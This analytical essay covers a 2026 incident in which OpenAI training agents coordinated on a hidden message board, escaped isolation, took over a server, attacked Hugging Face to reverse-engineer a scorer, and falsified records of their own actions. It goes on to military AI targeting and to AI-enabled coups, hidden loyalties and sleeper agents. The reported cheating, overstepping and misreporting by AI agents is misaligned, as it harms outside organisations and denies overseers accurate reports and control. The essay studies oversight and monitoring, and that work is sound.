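OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a layered system of this kind. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to larger AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work it covers. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alarms, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This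 rule is practical only if serious alarms are rare, since 3,000 a day would mean a new one about every 30 seconds.

Reading an agent's reasoning may not reveal what it is doing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cited research, some of it by Anthropic, in which models' written reasoning did not accurately reflect their goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

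### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI built much of this system after the July incident. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was using 898 security exercises to test how well its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off some of their safeguards and placed the agents in isolated environments. No model had ever solved 198 of the exercises, so some were probably impossible.

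Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated what the agents did (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that agents, usually ones with impossible exercises, began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

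The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training runs start leaving messages for each other. An OpenAI team sees some of this, along with forbidden internet use. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm. Responders trace it to the exercises and find the agents using a message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
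| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal server, and take it offline. The leaders responsible for handling incidents do not know about the message board. |
| 7 July | The exercises resume. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th. |
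| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public that someone has broken into its systems. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI. |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, realises that its own agents were probably the attackers, and says so. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

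Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked the other company mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, whereas OpenAI's report presents the attack as an attempt to find the answers to the exercises. The agents had already worked out answers that would have passed, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, a check that OpenAI had never built.

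Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they expected the results to be useful and tended to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly took part. A passage quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and did not take part. In a group of several hundred human employees, more would likely have refused, and someone would probably have called a manager.

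This was a serious failure of obedience, but the evidence does not point to a plan to escape human control. The agents were trying to get a better score on a test. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the falsifications were small trials meant to deceive the scorer rather than people, but supervisors rely on the same records.

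The investigation itself shows how hard it is to supervise agents on this scale. Three people spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models and had to leave much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, though Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, attributes only about 5% of the activity to that model. The investigators' search for falsified records missed a case involving the agent that had started the message board.

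Companies other than OpenAI have also had such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documents dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation.

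### The pauses

On 20 July OpenAI blocked the security exercises and, as Help Net Security reported, shut down the computing service that agents used during training. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. Six days later they found another version of the model still running. OpenAI had decided to stop the model completely, but it needed more than a week to find every copy.

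In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company said its new security work had caused great cost and delay. But it wrote in September that it "did not halt all research".

In September, another research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents succeeded, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used, tightened its monitoring and barred internet access during frontier training. It said it had found no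 route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out harder routes.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had reported on a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, which found several new weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

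### Did OpenAI notice in time?

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. It linked its agents to the attack about a day after the alarm of 19 July, told Hugging Face immediately, and told the public a day later. It shut down a research model, delayed work on its next products, and gave outside investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Its August report described warnings that its staff had missed.

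Those warnings are the main evidence against the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI failed to act on several of them. OpenAI restarted the exercises two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its servers, and Hugging Face, not OpenAI, ended the attack. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) highlights that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

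On balance, OpenAI noticed late and then responded firmly. The alarm of 19 July concerned its own systems, and the investigation that followed would probably have led to Hugging Face even if Hugging Face had published nothing. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI would then have told the public. The Straits Times reports that by late October, after a review prompted by the July incident, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of these cases may be trivial, but there were enough of them that OpenAI seems to have been missing a good deal.

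In June and July the tools raised alarms and people investigated, but they treated each alarm as a local security problem, and what the first responders learned about the message board did not reach the leaders who needed to know. Better monitors would not have fixed that. The 30-minute rule might, because staff are now meant to stop the agents unless they can show that the alarm is false. In June the agents kept running because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop them. The September pause is some evidence that OpenAI had become more cautious, since the company stopped training over an incident it said it had contained.

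OpenAI also says, based on its own preliminary tests, that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging for customers, but less reassuring about a company's internal AI agents, which may run on newer models with fewer safeguards and have access to the systems that train their successors.

Outsiders can judge most of this only as far as the company lets them. OpenAI set the dates of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, agreed to the seven questions they could investigate, and could remove non-public information from their report. Assessing how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own response worked was outside the investigation's scope. The investigators say they knew that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they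 stand by their conclusions. One LessWrong commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents if companies do not agree to it themselves.

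## Can commanders keep real authority over AI that acts faster than they can check?

OpenAI could pause training while it repaired its safeguards, but a commander at war may not be able to turn off the software while the enemy is still attacking. Military mistakes are also harder to undo than bad code, since an officer who approves a strike on the wrong building cannot reverse it.

### What the US military is using

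The US Department of Defense runs a website, GenAI.mil, that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. The site gained 1.5 million users in six months, according to *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026). In March 2026, during the department's dispute with Anthropic, CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reported that the company's Claude was still the only large language model working on the department's classified systems. In May the department signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks, according to Executive Gov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

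The main system for choosing targets is Maven, made by the software company Palantir. It gathers satellite pictures, intercepted signals and other data on a digital map, and every regional command uses it (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that staff used to move possible targets by hand between eight or nine separate systems. According to sources cited in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026), tools including Claude searched the data for possible targets during the 2026 war with Iran and passed them to commanders.

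In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and give commanders options "within seconds" (Edwards 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). The first uses include "predictive targeting" (MeriTalk, *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*), but commanders still decide what to strike.

Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of its enemies, treats AI agents much like new recruits. Each agent learns a soldier's job, such as data engineer or host analyst, and must qualify before it joins a mission (TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*). In October the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said all of this work still had a human in the loop (MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents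 on Its Networks*, 2026). He also said that no agent had yet strayed and that he wanted to loosen the limits gradually (The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*).

AI agents may work too fast for humans to keep checking what they do. According to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026), Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months, or about 130 working days. If checking the work took a tenth as long as doing it, every two days of the agent's work would need 13 days of checking, enough to keep six or seven people busy. A board within the command decides which tasks agents may do unsupervised, and the time needed for checking will give it a strong reason to approve them.

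The same command is seeking agents that would work almost alone. Sam Biddle described the programme, ECHOTRIBBLE, in The Intercept's *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026). An agent would enter an enemy's network, find targets, copy itself onto nearby computers, disable or delete the targets, and then erase itself. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) quotes a requirement that the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". Operators could set triggers in advance to determine what the agent attacks and where. The programme was at an early prototype stage in October, and Biddle could not establish whether a working tool existed.

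The agent would contact the Army as little as possible because the enemy might detect each message, but without those messages its operators could not tell whether it had gone astray. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked whether such an agent might pass through an American water utility on its way to a target and disable the utility too (Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*).

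### Approving, vetoing and setting the aim

"Human control" can describe very different arrangements. They are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the human does nothing.

| What the human does | If the human does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | Nothing happens | A commander picks a target from a list that Agent Network has prepared |
| Can veto an action | The action goes ahead | A defence system fires at incoming missiles unless its operator stops it |
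| Sets only the aim | The action goes ahead, and the human may hear of it later | An ECHOTRIBBLE agent hunts for targets inside an enemy network |

Officers call an arrangement "in the loop" if the system needs an operator's approval to strike, and "on the loop" if it doesn't. The two may look alike on a quiet day, when the operator has time to consider everything. When the operator falls behind, an in-the-loop system builds up a queue and misses opportunities to strike, while an on-the-loop system strikes targets that nobody has examined.

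A veto also requires the operator to notice the problem and the machine to respond in time. Hehir (2026) reports in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that a drone in a US Navy test was out of human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat.

The Pentagon expects humans to move from approving AI systems' actions towards vetoing them. In April it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the document and described it in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and writes that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also contains warnings against relying too heavily on AI without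 human oversight, and it leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that current AI systems do not select or strike targets autonomously.

Setting only the aim has precedent, since generals have never approved every shot. Under "mission command", a commander explains what a unit should achieve and lets its leaders decide how, even when they are out of contact. Nichols argues that the military should command agents in the same way, after testing them on realistic missions. His own experience comes from running several dozen agents at home as a hobby, to find cheap computer hardware.

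Mission command depends on knowing what a subordinate can do, which is hard to judge with AI. Nichols points out that in METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander can trust a sergeant who can plan a night raid to read a map, but an agent that succeeds at hard tasks may still fail easy ones. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, told The Intercept that the Marines can trust a 19-year-old corporal with live ammunition because the corporal knows enough about the world to sense when he shouldn't fire. Marcellino said publicly available AI lacks this knowledge.

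A corporal is also answerable for what he does, and may refuse an unlawful order. Nichols accepts that an AI agent cannot be answerable, and concludes that its commander must own all the risk. That rule is clear, but a commander who cannot follow what the agents are doing would be responsible for decisions he or she had no real chance to prevent.

### What US policy requires

The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The original text, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once a person has switched it on. The directive requires reviews, as well as designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking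 Defense (2023) that it does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

The word "appropriate" can cover approval, a veto or a well-chosen aim. That flexibility makes sense for a rule that has to cover both missile defences and sniper drones, but it means the directive guarantees no minimum amount of human checking. A comparison of allied policies, published on the Australian Army website The Cove, shows that Britain's formula, "appropriate human oversight", is just as flexible. Campaigners want a stricter standard, "meaningful human control".

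The definition also leaves out much of what AI agents do. A system that finds a building, labels it a barracks and puts it at the top of a commander's target list is not an autonomous weapon, because a human still approves the strike. Yet the commander may know little about the building beyond what the system has shown. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* therefore proposes treating the software used between sensor and strike as a weapon system in its own right. The directive also exempts cyber weapons, so it would not apply to ECHOTRIBBLE.

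On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Members of Congress have tried to put parts of it into law because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive at any time. A defence bill described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* would require human judgment but does not specify what that judgment would consist of. The bill would also require reports to Congress on testing and on incidents involving autonomous weapons.

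The Pentagon does not always follow its own guidance on responsible AI. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles are set out in a non-binding memo. But the office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

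### Ten officers and 10,000 targets

Suppose ten officers each work a twelve-hour shift every day, deciding whether to approve targets that an AI system has proposed. Together they have 120 hours a day, which allows 7.2 minutes per target if the system proposes 1,000 a day and 43 seconds if it proposes 10,000.

The US military has already reached the lower figure. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that it was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day in its campaign against Iran and striking most of them. He said a human was still in the loop.

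An officer can read a summary and glance at a picture in 43 seconds, but needs longer to find out when the picture was taken, who uses the building now and what stands next door. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, the ten officers can complete 240 a day, which is 24% of 1,000 targets but only 2.4% of 10,000.

Mistakes could therefore grow much faster than the number of targets. Suppose 2% of proposals are wrong, and officers catch 90% of the wrong ones when they have seven minutes for each proposal but only half when they have 43 seconds. If they review 1,000 proposals at the slower pace, 20 are wrong and two get through. If they review 10,000 at the faster pace, 200 are wrong and 100 get through, so ten times as many proposals lead to 50 times as many mistaken strikes. The catch rates are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse.

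The military could also assign more officers. Spending 30 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 42 officers one twelve-hour shift, and 10,000 targets would take 417. They would need training in reading images and in the law of war, but a force with more than a million people on active duty could find them, so rushed approval at this scale is largely a staffing decision. The checks might not slow the campaign much either. Montgomery said that the next strike could follow in under four hours, which leaves time for half-hour checks if there are enough officers to do them.

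Commanders' checks have to catch mistakes like the February strike that hit an elementary school beside an Iranian naval base in the city of Minab. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, according to Bloomberg, or at least 168, according to Iranian state media. Democrats in Congress asked whether AI was partly to blame, but Hehir, a critic of military AI, writes that most of the blame has fallen on human error. People can make this kind of mistake without AI, but a faster system gives its operators more chances to make it.

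On 16 September, witnesses at a congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026, *Questions for Congress*) set out what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. The answers may be hard to get. Asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024 that reportedly involved AI and killed civilians, the department replied that it could not determine whether AI had played any part, according to Hehir. A court or legislature cannot judge how well officers supervised an AI system if nobody recorded its use.

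### Do people overrule machines?

An officer with plenty of time may still accept whatever the computer suggests, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had students monitor the instruments of a simulated aircraft, some with the help of a computer that was usually right. Students with the computer missed about 41% of the problems it failed to point out, compared with 3% for students without one. They followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

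In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military task, identifying aircraft in a hypothetical crisis. Participants first gave their own answer, and some could then change it after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course on AI might make them more likely to over-rely on it.

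Chatbots have a similar effect. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot secretly set to answer some of them wrongly. People with the chatbot scored about 25 percentage points higher than people working alone when it was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying for correct answers and giving feedback weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

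None of these participants was a trained officer deciding whether to kill someone, and training and fear of a terrible mistake might make officers more careful. But training and fear don't always prevent such mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

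Officers may approve most of the targets an AI proposes because most are right, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that they are deferring too much. An army could test their review by adding targets it knows to be false to the list and removing them before anyone acts on them. If officers approved 12 of 20 false targets, their commander would know that the review caught only 40% of mistakes of that kind. The test would take some of the officers' time, but without something like it, neither the commander nor a legislature can tell whether human review is catching mistakes.

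### The case for AI in the headquarters

Military leaders reply that AI strengthens human judgment. Stanley says Agent Network gives commanders better information sooner while "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring that AI was not making lethal decisions.

There is some evidence that agents save time. An Army team working with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division built an agent that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and another team project shortened a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds (MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*). An officer who no longer has to collect the pictures and reports on a building can spend that time thinking about them.

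AI can also check targets. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. It could make these comparisons for 10,000 targets without using any of the officers' time. Human checks also fail, and in many wars tired analysts with old maps have led forces to bomb the wrong buildings.

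These are good reasons to use AI, but commanders gain time for judgment only if they don't fill the hours it saves with more work. An officer who finishes a 100-hour task in 15 hours could spend the other 85 checking the result, or repeat the task five more times. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers coped with the extra work mainly by approving more of it without comment. A military under attack would have much stronger reasons than a software company to put volume ahead of checking.

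### The pressure to delegate more

Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, said that the Army still worked at human speed while adversaries were operating at machine speed, and that it had to catch up. Scale AI, which sells agent systems to the Pentagon, compares the advantage of speed to making three chess moves for each of the opponent's. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) presents a commander's move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" as a central theme of the company's plan.

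The value of speed depends on the target. When hundreds of drones and missiles are approaching, nobody can examine each one before it lands, and a mistaken shot usually wastes only an interceptor, unless it hits a friendly aircraft. A launcher that will drive away in five minutes is a harder case. A headquarters building will still be there in a few hours, so letting AI strike it without a careful check gains almost nothing. The strongest argument for delegating decisions to AI comes from missile defence, and it does not justify delegating decisions to strike buildings.

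In Ukraine, jamming has encouraged autonomy more than the speed of decisions has. A pilot normally steers an attack drone by radio and often loses contact just before it hits. Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) describes a partial remedy, in which software guides the drone to its target over the last stretch. Bondar reported that this raised the success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The pilot still chooses the target, but nobody can call the drone back once the link is gone.

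Outsiders know less about Russia and China. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that it had found Nvidia computers capable of recognising targets in Russian attack drones. Russia has also voted against United Nations resolutions on autonomous weapons. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted one of Meta's open-weight Llama models to answer military questions, a much more limited use than choosing targets. China told a UN meeting in 2018 that it favoured banning fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. Its criteria included that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This evidence does not show that either country has given up human approval of strikes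 in general, but the fear that one might do so can still lead a rival's planners to give it up themselves.

The United States is also creating institutions with an interest in autonomy. At the end of September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, partly because the Pentagon was buying new technology too slowly (Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026)). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing the command, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

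In the book chapter *AI as Strategist*, RAND researcher Mazarr (2026) considers the extreme case of delegation, in which governments let AI systems direct strategy against each other, judging the other side's intentions and answering its moves. He gave scenarios to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and had them respond to one another. Their responses suggested a contest in which each side would make dozens of moves a day in search of an advantage. Even models that recognised the danger of escalation could be drawn into a cycle of moves that led towards conflict. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because he ran only a few scenarios on a few models.

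He doubts that leaders will ever hand over strategy completely. But they might keep the formal right to intervene and be afraid to use it. If each side made 48 moves a day, a cabinet that met every morning would meet after its AI had made 48 moves and the enemy had answered them. The ministers could order a halt, but the enemy's AI would keep moving while they worked out what their own had done.

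## What checks remain when rulers and owners no longer need human workers and soldiers?

If an AI army always obeyed its commanders, they would no longer depend on people to carry out their orders. Governments and owners have always needed people to grow food, staff offices, fight wars and pay taxes. They have had to bargain with ordinary people as a result, which has given those people some power even where the law gave them none. Two arguments assume that AI could remove this need. One is that somebody could use AI to seize power, and the other is that people could lose their influence without anyone planning it, as fewer and fewer institutions depend on them.

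### Does power come from being needed?

According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with the computer scientist David Duvenaud, Duvenaud argues that liberal democracy arose because states needed educated, free citizens. Some history supports this. Many countries gave women the vote during or soon after the First World War, when women did much of the factory work. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men too young to vote and sending them to Vietnam.

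Other cases show that being needed gives people power only if they can withhold what others need from them. The plague of 1347 to 1351 killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, which left lords short of labour. In England, peasants could leave for a better offer, wages rose despite a law against it, and serfdom gradually died out. In much of eastern Europe, lords eventually responded to scarce labour by tying peasants more tightly to the land. American planters depended on enslaved workers, who had no vote and could not legally leave.

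People who do little paid work can still be protected by their ties to people who work. Governments are usually afraid to cut pensions, because pensioners have working children who care about them and most workers expect to be old one day. Even the Nazi government had to take such ties into account. It killed some 70,000 disabled patients in 1940 and 1941. After protests from families and clergy, Hitler halted the central programme, though doctors went on killing patients less openly. His government was fighting a world war and needed those families to work and fight for it. If machines did all the work, nobody would have a relative whom the government needed.

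Rulers have also tried to avoid depending on the people they ruled. For centuries, many Muslim rulers bought boys from outside their lands, trained them as soldiers and then freed them. These soldiers, called mamluks, had no family or estates in the country they served, so a sultan with enough of them could rely less on local tribes and nobles. The Egyptian sultan al-Salih Ayyub, who reigned from 1240 to 1249, built up regiments of them. In May 1250, months after his death, the mamluks murdered his son and heir, Turanshah, and their leaders took power. Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

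Al-Salih had freed himself from one group of people by depending on another, whose loyalty did not pass to his son. Several later sultans also tried to found dynasties, but another powerful mamluk often took the throne instead. This suggests that a ruler can't escape dependence merely by choosing soldiers with no local ties. That dependence did little for ordinary Egyptians, who gained no say in the government when their sultan lost control of his army.

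Unlike the mamluks, an AI army might have no ambitions of its own, and its ruler might then depend on nobody. If it had hidden ambitions, it could kill him, as the mamluks killed Turanshah. Somebody would also have to decide whom the machines should obey after the ruler's death, and whoever controlled that setting could become very powerful while the ruler was still alive.

### How coups depend on cooperation

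Even a general needs other people's help to seize power. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains why, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers don't want to fight each other, so in a crisis they try to join whichever side they expect to win. A plotter therefore has to convince them that he has already won. He might seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals support him, or call the generals together and tell them that they have all agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each concludes that the others are part of it.

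Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could be enough to carry out a coup if the rest do nothing because they don't know what their colleagues think. The same reasoning explains why military coups are very rare in established democracies, where soldiers expect each other to defend the constitution.

Controlling the army may not be enough to run a country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because dissatisfaction was so widespread. The military government needed the rest of society to cooperate, but a government with sufficiently capable AI might be able to replace the people who refused.

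An unlawful order is less likely to succeed when it needs many people's cooperation. If it has to pass through 20 officers, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, it gets through only 12% of the time. Real officers don't decide independently, since one refusal may encourage others and one general's silence may persuade the rest to stay silent. Copies of a single AI model are an extreme case. If one copy obeys an order, the others probably will too, so 20 copies in a chain of command might be hardly more of a check than one.

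### Staff who answer to one person

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how people could deliberately use AI to seize power. It focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No army had anything like this in 2026, when American officers still approved the strikes that AI systems proposed.

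The most open way to use such AI would be to replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey one leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robots during a confrontation with a rival power. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. When the head of state later gives an illegal order, the robots sometimes obey it. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that under current law it might be completely legal to program military robots to follow the commander in chief's instructions.

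Courts and legislatures could do little to restrain a leader who no longer needed human workers and soldiers, because they rely on officials and soldiers to enforce their decisions. If an official resigned in protest, the leader could give the job to an AI system. Strikes would have little effect on a government whose ports and power stations ran without human workers.

A leader could also misuse an AI civil service without using force. Many governments have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could have every opponent's tax return examined line by line and leave supporters alone. Each audit might be lawful on its own. Forethought is especially worried about automating bodies whose job is to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

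The report's main remedy is to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. It also recommends that nobody command enough military AI to seize power alone. Small groups of machines could report to different officers, so a general would still have to persuade human subordinates. Alternatively, a large group could act only after several senior officials approved its orders, perhaps with a court able to veto them. The report tentatively suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. It also suggests remote off-switches that do not depend on the AI's judgment.

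### Who decides which orders are lawful?

A rule against unlawful orders works best when the law is clear. If a president who has lost an election orders the army to arrest the winner, a well-trained AI system should refuse. But if two candidates both claim to have won and the courts disagree, an AI army told to obey the lawful president would have to choose between them. Human soldiers would face the same choice, but thousands of people would be making it. If every machine ran the same model, that model's choice would in effect settle the dispute, and the company that trained it would have had the most influence over that choice.

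A company could abuse this position by writing rules that protected itself, for example by training the army's AI to treat any seizure of the company's data centres as unlawful. Legislators could reduce the danger by reading and debating the rules in advance. Forethought recommends that developers share the full rules for military systems with several outside bodies, publish a redacted version, and have many independent groups test the systems in many imaginary crises. Testing would expose a badly written rule, but it might not reveal that a company had trained its AI to follow different rules from the ones it disclosed.

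Mistaken refusals are another problem. Suppose an AI army receives a million lawful orders a year and wrongly refuses one in a thousand. Its commanders would face 1,000 mistaken refusals, some of them in battle, and would soon demand the power to overrule the machines, which a plotter would also need. If the commander in chief could overrule refusals without anyone else's approval, the rule would not restrain him or her. Requiring several officials from different institutions to agree would be safer, but slower in an emergency.

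Training AI systems to do nothing whenever the law is unclear could help a coup succeed, even though it would limit their power more than letting them choose a president. In Davidson's account, a small force can win if everyone else stays in barracks. If nine-tenths of an army's machines stopped at the first sign of a constitutional crisis, a plotter who controlled the remaining tenth would have no opposition.

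Training AI systems to ask whether their operators have the right to command them could also worsen the first danger, that AI systems escape control. Engineers need to be able to correct or shut down a faulty system, but a system trained this way might mistake an urgent shutdown for a coup. Military AI should therefore refuse to take part in clear abuses, such as firing on a parliament, but should not resist being switched off. A plotter could still switch off the systems defending the government, so control of the switch has to be divided as well.

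### Hidden loyalties

The AI might also appear to serve the public while secretly serving one person. Forethought's main example is a chief executive who has replaced most of a company's researchers with obedient AI systems. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation passes the loyalty on to the one it builds. Eventually an army buys the resulting systems, and no one but the executive needs to know that they are loyal to him.

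An army would test such systems before using them, but the tests might come too late, because a system that already had a hidden loyalty could help its successors pass. Auditors might also have weaker AI than the company they were checking, or no access to its training data. If one company were far ahead of the others, it might be the only organisation able to detect hidden loyalties in its own systems.

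There is some evidence that hidden loyalties are technically possible. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a trained behaviour until a particular signal appears. In April 2025, however, Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought that an executive would find it very hard to plant a hidden loyalty in a major model without anyone noticing. Whether anyone would notice depends largely on how many people still understand and check the work. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, almost a third of the code changes in April 2026 received no human review.

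Forethought proposes giving independent auditors access to the model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Different teams would control different stages of development, and more than one person would review every piece of code. Developers would also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short string of characters calculated from its parameters. Almost any change to the parameters would change the string, so inspectors could tell if somebody had altered the model later, but not whether it was trustworthy to begin with.

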